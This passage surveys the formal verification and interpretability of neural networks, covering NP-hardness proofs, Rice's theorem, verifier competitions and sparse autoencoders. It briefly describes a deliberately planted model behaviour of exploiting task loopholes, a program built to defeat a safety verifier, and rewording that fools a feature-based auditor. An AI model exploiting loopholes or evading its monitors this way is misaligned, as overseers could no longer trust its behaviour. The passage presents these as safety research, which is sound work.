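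A better method is to check which units are active, meaning that they pass on their input unchanged. At any distance from 0 to 10 metres, neither 20 − *d* nor 10 − *d* is negative, so both units are active. Then *y* = (20 − *d*) − (10 − *d*) = 10, so the car brakes at every distance in this range.

A wider range of distances needs more cases. Up to 30 metres, the two units have four combinations of active and inactive:

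- Below 10 metres both are active, and *y* is 10.
- Between 10 and 20 metres only the first is active, and *y* is 20 − *d*.
- Beyond 20 metres neither is active, and *y* is 0.
- The second can never be active without the first, because no distance is both below 10 and above 20.

The car therefore brakes at every distance below 15 metres and at no other.

A network with *n* ReLUs may have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network had more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their program splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and they found it could often ignore many units. But they argued that no method is likely to be fast on every network.

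### A logic puzzle inside a network

Researchers have argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The idea of the proof is to build a network that contains a logic puzzle. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, give an example with four statements, here called A, B, C and D. The task is to make each statement true or false so that all three of these requirements hold:

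1. A is true, B is true or C is true.
2. A is false, B is true or C is false.
3. B is false, C is true or D is true.

One solution is to make B and C true and A and D false. Four statements have only 16 combinations of true and false, but 100 statements have 2¹⁰⁰. The general problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete.

A network can encode the puzzle by using 1 for true and 0 for false. The first requirement becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C). The ReLU outputs 0 if at least one statement is true and 1 if all three are false, so the result is 1 when the requirement is met and 0 when it isn't. Where a requirement needs A to be false, the network uses 1 − A instead of A. It then adds the three results, and the total is 3 only if the values solve the puzzle.

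Now suppose the network is safe as long as the total stays below 3. It is then unsafe exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could quickly solve every such puzzle.

The proof that Katz and colleagues published contained a mistake. A network's inputs can be any numbers, so the proof has to exclude values such as 0.2, which mean neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added units to do this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units let such values through. They proposed a replacement, ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

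They also showed that verification is hard because of the ReLUs, not the weights. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so the cases multiply as ReLUs are added.

A failure can also be easier to confirm than a guarantee. Anyone who finds an unsafe input can demonstrate it by running the network once, but if no unsafe input exists, there may be no short proof of that. This is one reason testers can produce convincing evidence that a system is dangerous much more easily than they can for its safety.

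### The same puzzle in rules

An engineer could write the same puzzle as a set of if-then rules. Three rules cover the first requirement: "if A is true, requirement 1 is met", and the same for B and C. Six more cover the other two requirements. The last two rules are "if requirements 1, 2 and 3 are all met, brake" and "if the road is clear, do not brake."

The last two rules conflict if the road can be clear while all three requirements are met, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly find the conflicts in any set of rules could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. So finding conflicts in rules is hard in the worst case for the same reason that verifying networks is.

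The difficulty comes from chaining, in which one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. If rules don't chain and each has a simple list of conditions, a program can compare them two at a time. Two rules can apply together unless one requires something that the other excludes. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

But finding gaps is hard even without chaining. The rule "if A, B and C are all false, brake gently" fails to apply exactly when at least one of the three is true, which is the puzzle's first requirement. If an engineer writes a similar rule for each of the other requirements, any situation that no rule covers is a solution to the puzzle.

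ONCOCIN's table doubled with each new condition, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no checker could avoid this kind of growth for every set of rules. NP-completeness is therefore an objection to verifying rules as well as neural networks. Actual rule bases and networks may both be much easier to check than the worst case.

### Which models are easiest to explain?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues tested the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. They measured how much computation it takes, in the worst case, to answer questions about a model's decision. Their example is a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get a paper accepted, or whether its length and font size alone guaranteed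 its rejection.

The comparison covers three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. No path through the diagram may test the same input twice. The second is a linear model, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The third is a ReLU network with several layers. "Fast" in the table means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

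| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts alone guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| In how many of the remaining cases would the model say yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

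The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still.

Multilayer networks never do better than the other two, which supports the usual ranking. But two results complicate it. First, finding the shortest reason for a decision is hard even in an ordinary decision tree. Suppose a tree checks whether it is dark, then whether the road is icy, and slows the car on any icy road. On a dark, icy night, the path through the tree gives "dark and icy" as the reason, although "icy" would be enough. This is easy to see with two questions, but there is probably no fast way to find the shortest reason in every large tree.

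The second is that exact counting is as hard for a linear model as for a deep network. A linear model with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion input combinations, and if its weights are long numbers, there may be no good shortcut for counting how many exceed the threshold. However, Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting is fast for linear models with small whole-number weights, and that a good approximation is fast for any linear model. Under the usual assumptions about complexity, neither result holds for multilayer networks, so linear models still rank as easier to analyze in these two respects.

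For networks whose weights do not have too many digits, finding the smallest change is also harder with 36 layers than with 6, if another widely held assumption about complexity is correct.

The table compares two restricted kinds of model with one that is almost unrestricted, so it does not show that symbolic models are generally easier to explain than networks. A linear model is a neural network with no hidden layers, and it does well on three of the four questions. Multilayer networks do badly because they are so flexible. Barceló and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can reproduce any logical circuit without becoming much larger. Logical formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" without restriction would be just as hard to explain by these measures.

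The measure also doesn't account for whether a person can understand the model. A computer could quickly find the smallest input change that alters the output of a diagram with ten million branches, even though no one could read the diagram. Barceló and colleagues claim only that computing time gives a precise way to test popular beliefs about interpretability, not that it is the right definition of interpretability.

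### A network as a tree

If trees are easier to question than networks, an engineer might hope to convert one into the other. This is always possible for an ordinary ReLU network, because each unit raises a question with two answers, active or inactive. Once we know all the answers, the network is just a weighted sum. The braking network becomes the following tree:

- Is the distance less than 10 metres? If so, *y* is 10.
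- If not, is it less than 20 metres? If so, *y* is 20 − *d*.
- If not, *y* is 0.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, has such a tree. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input, so Rudin's objection that an approximate explanation must sometimes be wrong does not apply to it.

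The difficulty is the tree's size, which can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. Aytekin acknowledges that a first layer of 64 units leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so a network of 30 units can represent a tree with more than a billion leaves.

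Many branches are impossible, like the fourth case for the car, and a program can leave them out. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, show that the pruned tree grows only polynomially as the network's layers get wider. This helped them verify some tiny controllers faster, but the limit on the tree's size rises more steeply when the network has more inputs or layers. By their formula, for a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width of both multiplies the limit by 16 if there are two inputs and by 2²⁰⁰ if there are 100.

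Even one branch might be unreadable. The car's tree tests distance, but a tree made from an image network tests whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is above zero. Aytekin is right that the network and tree are equivalent, but this does not make the network understandable. The tree also repeats the network's mistakes, since it makes the same decisions.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

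Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as never giving a dangerous answer. No general method can correctly determine whether each possible program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify an advanced AI.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no verifier can always judge correctly whether a program is safe. If such a verifier existed, an adversary could write a program that contains a copy of it and runs that copy on the program's own code. The program would then do something unsafe if the verdict was "safe" and behave perfectly if the verdict was "unsafe", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

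This argument applies whether the program contains rules or weights, so it covers an expert system written in a general-purpose language as much as an AI agent built on a neural network.

The theorem applies to unrestricted rule-based programs but not to a single pass through a feed-forward network, which performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. On a digital computer the network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle determine whether a property holds by checking every one. For an input of *L* bits this takes 2ᴸ runs, which is usually infeasible.

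The problem returns when a network runs in a loop. A large language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers limit the text's length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, and Melo and colleagues recommend that such systems also be required to stop after a limited number of steps. A real computer has a finite number of states, but usually far too many to check.

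Rice's theorem also leaves a lot of room for verification. People can still prove properties of particular programs, as with the braking network. A verifier can answer "don't know" when its method is inconclusive, as with the simple bounds on *y*, without ever approving an unsafe program. The theorem also does not cover questions about how a program is built. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can determine by counting them.

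Melo and colleagues start with components already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Every system built this way is safe, so nobody needs a verifier that works on arbitrary programs. The permitted parts cannot produce the adversary's program, so it is not a threat.

Such a system can still include a network that nobody understands. In the car, an engineer could add a final step that brakes whenever the measured distance is below 10 metres, whatever the network outputs. One short proof then works for every possible setting of the weights. Melo and colleagues describe a general version in which a filter replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. The default may be less useful than the output it replaces, and someone still has to define what is acceptable.

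Gumbau Mezquita objects that this certifies only a fixed system. No method can determine, for every AI that can rewrite itself, whether the next version will still be safe. He concludes that the safety of a general system cannot be certified to last.

The first part follows from Rice's theorem, but the conclusion depends on what counts as general, which the theorem does not settle. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except its output filter. Its behaviour can keep changing, but every output still passes the filter. Gumbau Mezquita considers this kind of containment a sacrifice of generality, whereas an engineer might say that the AI has lost only the ability to give forbidden outputs.

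As happened after *Perceptrons*, researchers who accept the same theorem give almost opposite advice. Melo and colleagues tell developers to design systems from the start so that their properties can be proved, while Gumbau Mezquita tells them not to expect a lasting proof for a general system. Neither paper gives evidence that its conclusion came from a symbolic or connectionist allegiance.

### Representation and size

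Suppose a system has to report whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. A decision tree that tests one switch at a time needs more than a billion leaves, because every switch can change the answer. A network can compute the answer with 30 ReLUs, and a rule system can compute it with about 120 chained rules that record after each switch whether the count so far is odd or even.

The network and the rules are small because they reuse intermediate results, which a tree cannot do. This ability also lets them encode 3-SAT puzzles. For proof, it therefore matters most whether a representation is restricted or flexible, and each tradition has both kinds. Symbolic AI has restricted decision trees and flexible chained rules, and connectionism has restricted single units and flexible multilayer networks. A restricted form makes some questions much easier to answer, but it may need an impractical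 number of parts to do the same task as a flexible one.

Other differences come from size. The two-unit network and ONCOCIN's eight-row table are both easy to check completely, but the number of cases can double with each unit added to a network or condition added to a set of rules. Rewriting a large language model as rules would not remove this problem. The model runs on logic gates, so in principle an engineer could describe the whole calculation in chained rules about ones and zeros, but there would be an enormous number of rules, and they would be as hard to verify as the original model.

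The symbolic side's belief that rules are easier to read is not a theorem, but none of these results refutes it, because complexity theory does not measure how much names and reasons help people understand a system. The stronger belief that rules are always easier to prove things about is false, and so is the belief that nothing can be proved about a neural network.

The hardness results all concern the worst case. The puzzle network was designed to be hard to verify, and none of these theorems shows how many of the networks that developers train for useful work are equally hard to verify.

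## What experiments on trained networks have shown

The theorems don't settle how hard it is to check the networks people actually train. Since 2017, researchers have proved a good deal about small networks and learned to interpret parts of large ones, though they disagree about how far to trust these interpretations.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict",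 which means no turn.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could not rule out every dangerous combination of inputs. Katz and colleagues therefore looked for proofs with their program, Reluplex.

Reluplex first treats each ReLU's input and output as independent, then repairs any mismatches. In one small example, a network adds ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and Reluplex must determine whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Every number starts at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output up to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 to match. The network's input must then be 0.5, the second unit receives −0.5 and outputs 0, and no mismatches remain. Reluplex has found an input that meets the condition without splitting either unit into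 an active case and an inactive one.

Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. On the aircraft networks, splitting about a tenth of the 300 units often settled the rest. Proving one property of 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network. The worst case was 2³⁰⁰ combinations per network, so these networks were far easier to check than the worst case the theorem allows.

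Reluplex still took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove that, if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are good). It ran out of time on four more networks. In total, Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, each of one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36, and ran out of time in five.

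Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slower. The violations turned out to be acceptable behaviour because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so the specification was wrong even though the verifier had worked.

Katz and colleagues came from formal verification, and they built Reluplex by extending the kind of solver that logicians use. They compared it with four leading logic solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. None of the four solvers answered more than two questions, while Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. So researchers strongly committed to proof responded to neural networks by adapting their tools rather than declaring the networks uncheckable.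 They also acknowledged that Reluplex's answers are not strictly certain, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%.

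Three programs answered all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks. The winning program answered most of them in a few seconds, though faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017. The winner combines both methods from the braking example and uses tighter limits on each unit's output.

The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of questions.

| Networks | Weights in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
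|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

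The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 properties in that set. A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger. Architecture is also a difficulty. The winner left 77 questions unanswered about tiny transformers, the kind of network used in language models, even though their designers had already shrunk them and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The success rates for the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the designers had also removed the easiest transformer questions, while some questions about the classifier let only one pixel change.

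Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may be a real advance, but the competition couldn't confirm it because the designers had removed most pictures for which they could find a counterexample. A program that wrongly declared every network safe would probably also have scored 100%. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect.

The winning verifier gave one incorrect answer, while another gave 94 and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, people who accept a verifier's answer are trusting large, complicated software.

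Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write one of these programs, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second, answering 3,108 questions with none marked incorrect.

### What the proofs are about

Many of the image questions concern local robustness. The verifier starts with one picture, say of a stop sign, and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly. For the small transformers, "slightly" meant changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. A proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look almost identical to the original, so it doesn't cover a stop sign photographed from another angle.

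Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, at some loss of accuracy. In one of the competition's newer sets, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the answers for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified. Sutton's warning that restricting a design hurts performance applies here, even though nobody had built human knowledge into these networks.

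Verification is harder for text than for images because text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in brightness. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier without access to the model's internals may have to test every one of these sequences to prove a claim about them all. The alternative is to describe a set of texts by a rule, such as a grammar, and reason about the whole set at once.

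*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tackles a smaller problem, which is whether very slight changes to the numbers that represent a text inside GPT-2 can change the predicted next token. With the larger of two safety margins, the method certified 40% of its 50 samples at its headline setting. The smaller margin would have certified 54%, but it let through some wrong answers. The larger margin let through none in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the larger margin is wide enough, but it comes from testing, so the certificates are not strict proofs.

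None of these questions is like "Will this model help someone build a weapon?" Verifiers would need to be thousands of times more powerful to handle the largest language models, and someone would still have to write that question as a precise statement about numbers.

### Turning a network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, which Tegmark co-wrote, tested his plan to replace networks with ordinary code. Their networks read a list one item at a time and keep a short memory, which is itself a list of numbers. The method has four steps:

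1. Train networks of different sizes on a task, such as adding two binary numbers, and keep the smallest that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Simplify its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the memory as the network works, and look for a pattern. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded memories formed four tight clusters, enough to store two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry.
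4. Make a table of how each input changes the memory, find the shortest formula that fits the table, and write it as a program in Python.

If the memory stores whole numbers instead of bits, the clusters are evenly spaced. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5. The multipliers, 1, 2, 4 and 5, are the numbers the network is storing.

The program for addition reads two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are, just as people do when they add binary numbers on paper. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program works for binary numbers of any length.

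The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples, and missed 13 of the tasks that the extraction method solved. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so the method failed on almost half of the tasks that the networks could do. One of these was keeping track of the largest number so far. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred to give an accurate table. In other cases, there were no clusters to find because the network stored information as continuous quantities.

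One of the successes shows that having a program instead of weights can help very little. The task was to add the last five numbers in a list. Without some of the simplification, the method produced a Python program that starts with five variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, then repeatedly adds and subtracts them in different combinations. This program is symbolic and gives the right answers, but hardly anyone could tell why. The simplified program, also symbolic, is legible because it stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

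### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Michaud and colleagues discarded the network once they had the program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove how accurate the trained networks themselves were. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

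There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four such numbers. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If the lists had twenty numbers instead of four, there would be too many to try.

Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. A transformer assigns some amount of attention to each number. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as they give a number one smaller, then copy the number with the most attention. Given 12, 38, 40 and 5, such a network gives about 92% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 38, so it outputs 40.

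One proof uses only a little of this understanding. To cover the list 12, 38, 40, 5, it checks simpler lists that keep the largest and last numbers and include at most one other number from the list, such as 38, 38, 40, 5. Because of how attention averages numbers, a network that gets all the simpler lists right must also get the original list right. There are far fewer simpler lists, so this proof takes about 34 million operations, a four-millionth of the original total. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

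Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. They replace the network's exact attention pattern with the rule that larger numbers get more attention, and assume the worst about everything the rule leaves out. The best of these proofs takes about 2 million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. Without one mathematical trick, the guarantee falls to 34.9%, and some variants guarantee just 0.0003%. The networks are equally accurate in every case, but the guarantees are weaker because the explanation leaves out small details of how the networks work.

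Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding noise. Suppose an explanation ignores twenty small effects, each of which could shift the result by 1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 4.5. A proof has to allow for a total of 20 unless someone can show why the effects cancel. In a network with many layers, the errors can also multiply. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. Christiano, whose research centre funded the work, had been developing such estimates.

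Success on these small models does not show that either method would work on a language model. The researchers knew the right answer to every question, so they knew what to look for inside the networks and could state exactly what to prove. The tasks involved whole numbers and had short solutions. A language model also has far more layers through which small errors can spread. However, the experiments disprove the claim that training never produces anything a person can understand and prove things about.

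### Reading a large model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does in people. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

His optimism came partly from a tool called a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). Researchers had hoped that each number would stand for one concept, but most respond to several unrelated ones. Models represent many more concepts than they have numbers at each layer, so they store them as overlapping patterns.

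A layer with only two numbers might represent bridges as (1, 0), music as (0, 1), and sadness as (0.6, 0.8). When the layer contains (0.6, 0.8), the text might be about sadness, or partly about bridges and partly about music. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the layer's numbers from a large dictionary of patterns, using as few patterns as possible. It would represent (0.6, 0.8) as sadness, because that takes one pattern instead of two. This is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong for a text about bridges and music.

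Researchers call the patterns features. Another AI reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One was for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

A label on a feature has the same weakness as a label in Cyc, but researchers can test the feature's label by changing the feature. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin.

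In another experiment, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an undesirable behavior, such as exploiting a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This task is closer to what safety requires, although the investigating teams knew there was something to find.

Amodei had spent his career on neural networks, but he didn't think testing them was enough. He compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He also expected Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations, so he had both scientific and business reasons to be hopeful.

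### Disappointing results

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published much less encouraging results. The team used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds that were not in the training data. It compared them with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, much like the single unit that slows the car. The probe worked better, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

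In December 2025, the same team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and proposed to start from specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had released a large collection of them for others to use, so this change is good evidence that facts can outweigh loyalty to a method. But its members kept studying trained networks, so their allegiance had not changed.

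A probe detects only what researchers thought to look for. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would also reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and comparing the two methods on a known problem doesn't test that.

More recent experiments raise doubts about the features' reliability. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) imagine a safety auditor who reads the features that a request activates. A request about cultivating a pathogen most strongly activates features for laboratory cultures. After a small change of wording, it most strongly activates features for workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

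Researchers compared the 20 strongest features in five families of small open models before and after rewording a sentence. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, kept about 15 after the synonym replacement and about 10 after the full rephrasing.

Some of these changes may accurately reflect instability in GPT-2, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word edits. A faithful tool should detect such shifts, so the counts alone can't show whether the model or the autoencoder caused the changes.

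Ladner and Althoff adapted neural network verifiers to calculate the largest possible gap between a layer's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them across a set of rewordings. The gap was large in GPT-2's later layers. When they retrained one autoencoder with verification in mind, the upper bound they could prove on this gap fell by about 90%, but they could still guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording. They also had to analyze each layer separately, because verifiers could not yet handle the whole model.

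Ladner also helped to run the verification competition, so he and Althoff criticise interpretability from the side of proof. But they propose to repair it, and what they verify is an interpretability tool. Gross and colleagues had earlier used interpretability to shorten proofs. Both groups found the other approach more useful than a rivalry between camps would suggest.

### Training a network to be readable

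If ordinary training tangles concepts together, developers could change the training. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person has much less to follow.

Researchers traced how one model closed a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer detects the opening mark and its kind, and a later layer copies that kind from the mark to the end of the text. For tasks like this, the parts of the network that did the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

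MIRI had looked for an alternative to gradient descent. OpenAI's researchers instead pursued legible design within deep learning, keeping gradient descent but restricting what it could produce. The network learned the rule about quotation marks in training, but a person can check it almost as easily as a handwritten rule.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A company is unlikely to pay a hundred times more to train its best model just to be able to read it. The researchers hoped that small readable models could still help to explain large ordinary ones.

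### Is there a mechanism to find?

The strongest objection to trying to understand networks' internal workings comes from within deep learning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-invented GELU, an activation function used in GPT-2 and many later language models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should not expect a large network to reduce to mechanisms that people can understand.

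Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather. Meteorologists forecast storms without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without describing every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of what a network has learned is spread across huge numbers of weak connections and exceptions. If so, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out much of what the network does. They also point to years of interpretability research that has produced few practical results.

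They recommend working from the top down instead, by finding large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty and learning to control them. Hendrycks had helped develop that approach, so he too was recommending his own research.

Gross's experiments partly support the objection. Shorter explanations gave weaker guarantees, even for a network that only finds the largest of four numbers. But the success of the linear probe shows that people can get useful information from inside a model without understanding all of it. DeepMind accepts much of the objection in its pragmatic agenda, which still includes this kind of work.

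Others think that people have to understand networks, however hard that is. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect learned programs to be untidy mixtures of partial programs and rules of thumb, a view close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. The paper still argues that testing is not enough, because two networks can do equally well in training for different reasons. Platzer's rain detector illustrates this risk.

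They also give a mathematical reason why training might produce the wrong network even when the right one fits the data better. An idealised form of learning selects the solution with the lowest score, which is roughly *n* × *L* + *λ* × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average error and *λ* measures complexity. Suppose the solution developers want has an error of 0.50 and a complexity of 50, while a cruder one has an error of 0.51 and a complexity of 10. With 1,000 examples, the intended solution scores about 845 and the cruder one about 579, so learning selects the cruder one. The intended solution has the lower score only after about 43,000 examples.

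This result concerns Bayesian inference, which considers all possible settings of a network's weights at once, and nobody has shown that ordinary training follows it closely. If it does, developers could specify exactly what they want and still get a network that does well in tests but uses the cruder solution.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered that understanding such structure might be intractable, and replied that a project can be necessary even if it is very hard. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect success. A more hopeful reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that safety may not require explaining the whole model. Meteorologists can't explain every gust of wind, but they can recognise a hurricane. Researchers might learn to recognise deception without understanding how a model writes poetry, if deception leaves a consistent trace inside the model.

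## Researchers who changed their minds

Differences between Hinton's and Lenat's views could reflect their employers, their temperaments or the questions they were answering, as well as their allegiances. Comparing a researcher's views with their own from a few years earlier removes much of this confusion. If someone's view of AI safety changes while their training and tools stay the same, allegiance can't fully explain the view. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have all changed their views since 2022 and publicly explained why.

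### Dalrymple's conversations with language models

Dalrymple ran ARIA's programme on guaranteed safety until Ammann took over. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he called himself "the most formal verification of the formal verification guys" in AI safety, then added "or I was". He recalled that in about 2022 he had put the percentage chance of an AI catastrophe "in the 70s". By the interview he put it below 5%.

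The researcher who writes online as davidad had changed his mind about AI risk before. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, January 2026) covers the history of his views. At eight, he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. In about 2012, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he was "just not worried about AI risk". Programs that play the board game Go then convinced him that an AI could become dangerously capable without becoming wise.

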